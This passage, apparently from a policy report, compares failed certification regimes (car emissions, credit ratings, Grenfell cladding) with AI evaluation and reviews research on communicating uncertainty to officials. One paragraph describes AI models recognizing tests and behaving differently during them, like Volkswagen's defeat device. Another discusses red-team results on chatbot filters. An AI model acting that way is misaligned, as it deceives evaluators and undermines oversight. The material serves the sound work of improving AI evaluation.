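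Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, weather and route vary, so the rules allow some margin above the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer. The Commission had proposed a temporary ceiling of 128, but governments settled on 168. Bienkowska, the responsible commissioner, defended the compromise in *Bienkowska replies to EMIS Questions*, pointing out that diesel cars were then emitting about 400 on average. Transport & Environment (2019), a campaign group, called it a scandalous relaxation of the law and noted that most new cars already met the original limit. Both had a point, since the ceiling was over twice the legal limit but less than half of what diesel cars were emitting.

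The auditors found that the road test significantly reduced NOx from new diesel cars, and that a ceiling of 128 could have reduced it further, EUbusiness reported. Later rules have narrowed the margin to 10%. The auditors also warned that the cost of independent testing could limit its use, and that manufacturers might find new ways to adapt their cars to the tests. Road tests have rules about routes and speeds that manufacturers can study.

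### Ratings in the law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through the rest of "investment grade" to "junk". American banking regulators began to rely on ratings in 1936, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Investors paid for the manuals then, but from the early 1970s the agencies earned their income from the companies whose bonds they rated. Regulators meanwhile added ratings to rules for brokers, money market funds and insurers.

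Under a rule adopted in November 2001, an American bank had to hold about $4 of its own capital against $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 against $100 of securities rated AAA or AA, even if those securities consisted of mortgages. A good rating was therefore worth money to banks whether or not it was accurate. The law professor Frank Partnoy had argued in 1999 that the rating agencies were by then selling "regulatory licenses" more than information. There was also evidence that ratings could be plainly wrong, since the agencies did not cut the energy company Enron to junk until the month regulators adopted the rule, days before it went bankrupt.

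Mortgage securities were harder to rate than company bonds. A bank pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the pool in layers, and the top layer lost money only after the layers below it were wiped out. The top layer's safety depended on whether borrowers would default independently or together.

Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to the top layer is less than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose house prices fall one year in ten, and each loan has a 37% chance of default in those years and a 7% chance in others. The average is still 10%, but the top layer now loses money about one year in ten. The rating agencies had little experience of a nationwide fall in house prices, and their models greatly underestimated the damage it would do.

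The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006, and had cut 73% of them to junk. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later calculated that AAA mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, so many of the ratings were less wrong than the downgrades suggest. But a AAA security is supposed to lose almost nothing, and banks that had borrowed heavily against these securities couldn't wait until 2013 to learn how large the losses would be.

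Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave every federal agency a year to review its rules for any that relied on credit ratings. The agencies then had to replace references to ratings with whatever standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate. The section ended the automatic force of ratings in federal rules, but it did not ban them or stop issuers from paying for them.

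Regulators found it hard to replace credit ratings. Bank regulators redefined "investment grade" to mean that an issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments. Each bank must judge this for itself, and small banks without analysts still look at ratings. For mortgage securities, the regulators wrote a formula based on how many loans are behind on payments and how much protection the lower layers give. The formula is more transparent than a rating, but people can still design products to score well on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission removed ratings from its main rule on money market funds only in 2015, and from its rules on securities offerings in 2023.

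A rule can also become weaker even as the measure it relies on improves. State insurance regulators, who were not subject to section 939A, replaced ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from outside firms. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in 2013 that these estimates predicted losses better than ratings did. Yet insurers had to hold less than $4 billion in capital against these securities, while the old system would have required about $19 billion.

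This case is the clearest failure of the sole-basis test among the four. Under the rules, a bank needed less capital if the rating was high enough, regardless of what its own examiners thought of the loans.

### Fire tests and Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because of the new cladding, thin aluminum panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The final report of Martin Moore-Bick's public inquiry, published in September 2024, traces how these panels and the insulation behind them came to look safe in their documentation.

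The manufacturers come out worst. The Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among those who made and sold the products.

Arconic made the cladding panels used at Grenfell. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into hanging trays called cassettes, and those at Grenfell used cassettes. Tests from 2004 onward showed that cassettes performed far worse in a fire than riveted panels. Arconic kept this from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, which issued a certificate covering both forms in 2008.

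Celotex made most of the insulation. Its product had failed a large-scale fire test, in which testers build a complete section of wall and set a fire at its base. For a second test in 2014, the company added fire-resisting boards at critical points. The wall passed, and the published report did not mention the boards. The Inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the former government laboratory that ran the test, were complicit.

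Kingspan, which made a small share of the insulation, had passed the same kind of test in 2005. The result applied only to the exact wall tested, but Kingspan marketed its product as suitable for any tall building. It later changed the product but kept using the old result, which it withdrew only in 2020.

This last error can happen even when no boards are hidden in the test wall. A wall's behavior in a fire depends on how its materials, gaps and fixings work together, so no single component can pass such a test on its own. The builders at Grenfell could have learned very little even from an honest pass for Celotex, because the tested wall had cement cladding in front of the insulation and theirs had polyethylene.

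The certifiers should have caught some of this. The Inquiry concluded that the Board of Agrément had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and scrutinizing them, and it criticized BRE for poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigor. Architects, contractors and council inspectors then read the certificates carelessly or hardly at all, each apparently assuming that someone else had checked.

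In 2001 the government commissioned a large-scale test of aluminum panels with a polyethylene core, and the panels burned violently. Officials did not publish the result, and they kept guidance that accepted "class 0", a rating from small tests of how flames spread across a surface. Those tests showed little about how the core would behave once the aluminum failed. In 2013, after a fire in another London block had killed six people, a coroner asked the government to review the guidance. It had not finished the review when Grenfell burned. The Inquiry found that the department responsible for the guidance knew of the danger by 2016 and failed to act. This is the gravest failure of the known-limits test among the four cases, because the same department kept the guidance and paid for the 2001 fire test.

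In December 2018 England banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 meters tall. Combustible walls on those buildings can no longer qualify by passing a large-scale test, though walls on lower buildings still can. The government removed Class 0 from the official guidance in March 2025. The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, certificates that include all the supporting test results, and a duty on manufacturers to disclose a product's full testing history. Such disclosure would have revealed both Arconic's cassette results and Celotex's first failure. In February 2025 the government accepted the findings and committed to acting on all the recommendations.

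### What ended the reliance

The intervals below measure the time from strong contrary evidence to the first major change in official practice. They are rough because they depend on what counts as strong evidence.

| Case | What exposed the failure | Interval | What happened to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb detectors in Iraq | Blind tests and journalists, then a bombing | 14 years (2002 to 2016) | Removed |
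| Volkswagen | Road measurements by outsiders | 16 months in the United States, about 6 years in Europe | Kept, with a road test added in Europe |
| Credit ratings | Enron, then mass downgrades in a financial crisis | 9 years (2001 to 2010) | Removed from federal rules, still common in markets |
| Cladding | An unpublished government test, then a fire | 17 years (2001 to 2018) | Removed for tall residential buildings, tightened elsewhere |

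Good evidence took little time or money to get in at least two of these cases. The Mexican trial took an afternoon, and the road study cost less than three or four GT200s. Except in Volkswagen's case, nobody had to act on the evidence. California's regulators could repeat the measurements and keep the next year's models off the market. The physicists in Mexico could do neither, and in Britain the people who could have changed the guidance were the ones who had the bad result. In the other three cases, officials acted only after a disaster.

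Removing a signal worked best where it carried no information, as with the wands. Ratings carried some information, so regulators who removed them had to find replacements, and were still working on it 13 years later. Europe's approach to testing cars seems the best model for a test that is useful but easy to game. It uses a laboratory test, which allows fair comparisons, and a road test, which makes it much harder to build a car that is clean only in the laboratory.

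### How far the comparison with AI goes

The bomb detectors are the weakest parallel, because watermarks, the better text detectors and model evaluations all provide real information. Critics who call these tools dowsing rods are wrong, but the tools can be tested blind in the same way. A university could run its detector on a few hundred old essays by its own students, mixed with AI-written ones, and have someone who doesn't know which are which record the results. This would cost far less than a lawsuit.

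The Volkswagen case is closer, because some AI models also recognize tests and behave differently during them. But Volkswagen engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, so investigators could look for code and for people who knew about it. A model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no written record to find. The remedy is also harder to apply to AI. NOx is a single quantity that a meter can measure on any road, whereas the nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use, which works for common misbehavior but could easily miss a model that does something terrible once in ten million tasks.

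The Grenfell Tower fire is the closest parallel to AI evaluation. A fire test covers one complete wall, and an AI evaluation covers one version of a model with particular tools, instructions and safeguards. A company that cites the evaluation after changing the tools is doing what Kingspan did when it cited an old fire test after changing its insulation, though the company may not mean to mislead anyone. The Inquiry's proposal to attach a product's full testing history would also suit AI, since a developer that reports only its last passing result leaves out earlier failures.

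Credit ratings are more of a warning about what could happen if laws come to rely on AI evaluations. Rating agencies had decades of default records, and their ratings of ordinary company bonds were fairly good. AI evaluations have no comparable record, but most laws so far give them much less automatic force than financial rules gave ratings. Legislators considering whether to let a good evaluation result settle a legal question should remember that removing ratings from financial rules took a long time.

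Another difference is that AI developers replace their models within months. A cladding panel certified in 2008 was the same panel in 2017, so a correction that came 17 years late still applied to occupied buildings. If flaws in AI tests took as long to come to light as in these four cases, regulators would learn of them long after the models that passed had been replaced.

All four cases were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often certification fails or whether officials are usually wrong to trust it. Passenger aircraft certification is a good counterexample. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of dying on a commercial flight was about one in 13.7 million per boarding in 2018 to 2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977. Better engines, training and air traffic control explain much of the improvement, but so does continued oversight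 after certification. Airlines and manufacturers must report faults, independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and regulators can order repairs or ground a whole fleet.

Even aviation's safety system failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. American regulators had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees and let the plane keep flying after the first crash in October 2018. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, and within days regulators had grounded the plane around the world. They could act quickly because they had the legal power and a plane crash is impossible to overlook. Some AI failures will be just as visible, but a model that helps somebody plan an attack may leave no evidence for investigators to find.

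## Telling decision makers what a result does not show

The British officials who kept the unsafe cladding guidance had a bad fire test result in their files. Somebody usually knows the limits of an AI test result, too. It is harder to explain those limits to the decision maker in a way that affects the decision. Psychologists have run experiments on this for decades, mostly with the public and occasionally with officials.

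### Probability words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favorable odds.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, tries to prevent this by defining its words. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words that way. In the study, 223 volunteers from a university community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and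 said what probability they thought the panel meant. Some volunteers saw no definitions, some could open a table of definitions at any time, and some saw a numerical range next to each word.

When the sentences had no ranges, 53% of the volunteers' estimates fell outside the panel's definitions. Adding ranges reduced this to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% without a range and 17% with one. The separate table of definitions helped only a little, so an annex is a poor place to define a word.

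Readers took probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than intended. If a safety report calls a serious failure "very unlikely", many readers will therefore make the opposite error to overreliance and think the risk is higher than the testers do.

A later study in 24 countries had similar results. Fordham University reports that most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words. Even when shown the numbers, only 40% of people gave answers that matched the panel's definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma.

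Organizations can also choose better words for probability. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) presents scales of probability words based on evidence about how people use them. Readers understood these scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC narrow a range when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

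### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials and companies may leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop believing them if they mention it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens, on 5,780 members of the public in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website.

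In the first experiment, people read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the number, another also saw a range, and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was when the researchers pooled all four. Ranges had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the numbers.

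Readers of a live article on the BBC site saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and some versions added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain but trusted it just as much.

Vague or unexplained caveats were less effective. Adding the word "estimated" didn't change how uncertain people thought a number was. Doubling the width of a range didn't either, probably because most readers can't tell whether a range is wide for that kind of statistic. A writer who gives a range should therefore say whether the conclusion would change at either end.

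### Natural frequencies

Some misunderstandings come from how numbers are presented. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes 24 experienced physicians who estimated how likely a patient with a positive screening test was to have colon cancer. They knew that 0.3% of people have the disease, that the test detects 50% of cases and that it wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 5%, but their estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. When another 24 physicians received the same facts as natural frequencies, which are counts such as 30 in 10,000 people, 16 got it right.

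Natural frequencies are counts that reflect the base rate. Suppose 2% of essays are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of human-written ones. In natural frequencies, 20 of every 1,000 essays are AI-written, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags about 10 of the 980 human-written essays, so about 18 of 28 flags are correct. The reader only has to compare two counts. This format probably helps because, as *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* explains, most errors come from how people picture the problem, not from the arithmetic.

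The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues taught 160 gynecologists to convert probabilities into natural frequencies. The share who could work out what a positive mammogram meant rose from 21% before the training to 87% afterward, according to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*. The same technique helps judges and attorneys understand a DNA match, which closely parallels a detector's flag in a misconduct hearing.

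Changing the format without training has a smaller effect. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of people solved such problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) attributes some of the remaining failures to "frequency phobia". The safest course with a minister or a disciplinary panel is to do the calculation for them and state that about 18 of 28 flags are correct.

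### What happened when officials took part

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 national security officials from over 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time. A randomly chosen group first spent an average of two minutes reading a briefing about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250, so the briefing closed about two-fifths of the gap, but the officials who read it still did worse on average than someone who claimed no knowledge. Each official took only one survey, so the study does not show how long the improvement lasts.

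Intelligence agencies have often avoided stating probabilities as numbers for fear of making a guess look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave officials imaginary military decisions with probabilities stated in either words or numbers. Among 199 officials who considered a hostage rescue, those who saw numbers supported it less (4.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33) and were more willing to wait for further information (4.11, compared with 3.14). In a larger exercise with three scenarios, 208 other officials showed no significant overall difference in support, although they responded to the same version of the hostage rescue much as the first group had. Numbers may therefore have made officials more cautious, and did not make them reckless.

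But when the officials had to estimate probabilities themselves, they were more overconfident with numbers than with words, especially the weaker forecasters. An agency that asks its testers for numerical estimates should probably give them something like Friedman's briefing first.

At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers how much the world would warm by 2100, then showed them climate model forecasts and asked again (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*). On average, the policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They moved closer to the forecasts when the chart showed every model's estimate instead of only an average and a range. The format made no difference to 140 business students, so a test on students alone would have missed the effect. For AI, this suggests showing officials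 the result from each team of evaluators, not just a combined score.

| Experiment | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues | Public | How people read probability words |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Public | Trust in a number and its source |
| Gigerenzer's training | Doctors | Ability to interpret a positive test |
| Friedman | Officials | Accuracy of their own probability judgments |
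| Friedman and colleagues | Officials and public | Support for imaginary military action, and accuracy of probability judgments |
| Bosetti and colleagues | Officials and students | Beliefs after seeing forecasts |

None of these experiments tracked a real policy decision. They show that format affects understanding and sometimes stated preferences, but not that it would change what a minister does.

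### Formats that keep the limits attached

Someone summarizing a briefing can leave out even a well-written caveat. Limits are more likely to last if they are part of the result itself, as when a watermark detector can return "inconclusive".

Medicine has the most widely used system, GRADE, in which the experts who write treatment guidelines rate their certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies normally start at low. The experts lower the rating if the studies are badly run, too small or inconsistent, if they don't directly address the question, or if unpublished results seem to be missing. They then separately rate how strongly they recommend the treatment.

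The same rules would work for much AI evidence. The randomized trial of AI help for laboratory novices would start at high certainty. It would drop at least one level for imprecision, because its estimate of AI's effect had a wide margin of error, and another for testing mid-2025 models if the question is about late-2026 models. A minister would see "low certainty" next to the finding without needing to understand confidence intervals.

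GRADE does not stop people from going beyond the evidence. Alexander and colleagues found in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (2014) that more than half of the organization's strong recommendations rested on evidence it had rated low or very low. GRADE allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in some situations, such as a life-threatening emergency. But because the organization had published its ratings of both the evidence and the recommendations, outsiders could see the mismatch and ask for a reason.

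A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The writer divides the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a reviewer can check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to try. To argue inability from a hacking test, the developer would have to support every assumption that links the test to real attacks, so a reviewer could see where evidence was missing.

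People can also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe. It is hard to tell how much safety cases reduce accidents, because the industries that adopted them changed many other practices at the same time.

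Reporting standards are more modest, because they specify only what a report must include and not whether the system is safe. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it should explain, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people perform on the same test, and what result would have changed their conclusion. Medical journals have used a similar checklist for randomized trials, called CONSORT, since 1996. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues found that trial reports were more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, though still often incomplete, but this doesn't show that the reports led to better decisions.

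AI research could do much better here. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It proposes reporting a model's capability, its behavior under attack and its developer's openness separately, because combining them can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 90 for capability, 30 for behavior under attack and 90 for openness has the same average as one that scores 70 on each, but it is much easier to break.

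For each attack result in their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban also recorded the model, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the person or program that judged success. The number of attempts matters because an attack that rarely works on the first try may well succeed within a hundred.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit of a whole company justifies.

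| Level | Basis for the auditors' conclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about particular systems | Best current practice, proposed as the baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at company-level risks | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller range of systems and practices | Not yet feasible |
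| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A clean audit at AAL-1 would therefore be weak evidence that a company had hidden nothing. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Several of these researchers work for organizations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the demand for audits, but labeling the strength of an audit is a good idea whoever proposes it. The name could mislead people because the level describes confidence in the audit, and an audit at AAL-4 could conclude that a company is dangerous. Someone should check how officials interpret the label before it is written into law.

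Nobody seems to have tested STREAM, the assurance levels or layered reporting on the people who would make decisions with them.

### A statement for a minister

Suppose a minister's briefing contains the sentence "Red teaming found no serious failures." Stanford HAI's procedure of comparing the claim with the test exposes the problem at once, since the sentence covers every kind of failure and no team tests for them all. With invented details, a better version might read:

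> In October, twelve outside specialists spent 600 hours trying to get version 4 of this chatbot, with its public filters on, to help make a biological weapon. No method produced correct answers to five of our ten test questions, which we would have counted as a failure. The same team broke version 3 in 40 hours. The team still thinks it likely (60% to 80%) that somebody will get past the filters within six months. It did not test the model without filters, or for help with cyberattacks. This finding expires on April 30, or sooner if the company changes the model, its tools or its filters, or if anyone reports a successful attack. The finding supports a public release in which the company monitors for attacks and can withdraw the model within hours. It does not support publishing the model's weights, because users could then remove the filters.

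The time the team took to break version 3 is evidence that the team could have broken a weak system. If the testers wrote down the criterion for failure beforehand, stating it prevents anyone from redefining "serious" after seeing the results. The estimate of 60% to 80% combines a word with a range, as Budescu and colleagues recommend. The estimate is the team's judgment, because 600 hours of connected attempts don't allow a statistical calculation. The experiments on officials suggest that such judgments tend to be overconfident.

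The final paragraph of the statement does the most to prevent overreliance. The same test provides reasonable support for one kind of release but is almost irrelevant to the other, and a minister who sees only "no serious failures" can't tell which case applies.

A press officer may still cut all this to one sentence. The testers can supply that sentence themselves and include the main limit in it, since half a sentence is harder to drop than a paragraph of caveats. They could write, "Specialists failed to break the chatbot's biological weapons filters in 600 hours, but expect that somebody will within six months."

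A civil service college could easily test whether the longer statement works. It could give half of a class the original sentence and the other half the longer statement, then ask each official whether to allow the release, publish the weights or order another test. Friedman's surveys took about twenty minutes of work for each class, including individual feedback.

### Objections

The evidence suggests that people ignore vague caveats but respond better to specific ones. Readers overlooked the word "estimated", and the UK government's press release on AI safeguards dropped limits that the researchers had stated clearly. But in *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), Schwartz and Woloshin found that a specific caveat helped. They asked nearly 3,000 American adults to choose between a drug shown to prevent heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol.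 Without an explanation, 59% chose the first drug. A short note that a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks raised this to 71%. Similarly, AI tests tend to measure a substitute for the outcome people care about. However, the choice in the study was hypothetical, the participants weren't officials, and more than a quarter of those who saw the note still chose the other drug.

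Some supporters of regulation worry that admitting uncertainty gives their opponents a reason to delay, as has happened before. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC use uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings, and in 1969 a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The hostage rescue experiment also showed that more precise information can make officials more willing to wait. A little evidence points the other way. In one of the experiments on trust, people with negative and positive attitudes to immigration reacted in the same way to uncertainty about migration figures. But these were ordinary readers, not lobbyists, and no experiment seems to have measured whether stating a test's limits slows legislation.

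The objection also applies only to alarming results, whose limits can be used to argue for waiting. The limits of a clean result usually support more testing or stronger safeguards, so telling a minister that a red team never tried cyberattacks does not weaken the case for regulation. When a result is alarming, the best way to prevent needless delay is to state which decision the evidence already supports, such as a temporary halt, and the likely consequences of waiting for more evidence.

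Good evidence supports the worry that a long list of caveats hides the important one. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (2017), Sivanathan and Kakkar studied American drug advertisements, which have to list side effects. People who heard about both serious and minor side effects, such as heart attack and dry mouth, judged the drug's overall risks to be less severe than people who heard about only the serious ones. A minister who reads a long list of mostly trivial limits may likewise be more reassured than one who reads about only the worst.

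The minister's version should therefore state one main limit and perhaps two others, and everything else should go in a technical report written to a standard such as STREAM. The author can choose the limits by asking whether each one would change the minister's decision if it turned out to matter. The evaluator should do the choosing, because a company that wants to release its model has an obvious reason to lead with a limit that doesn't threaten the release.
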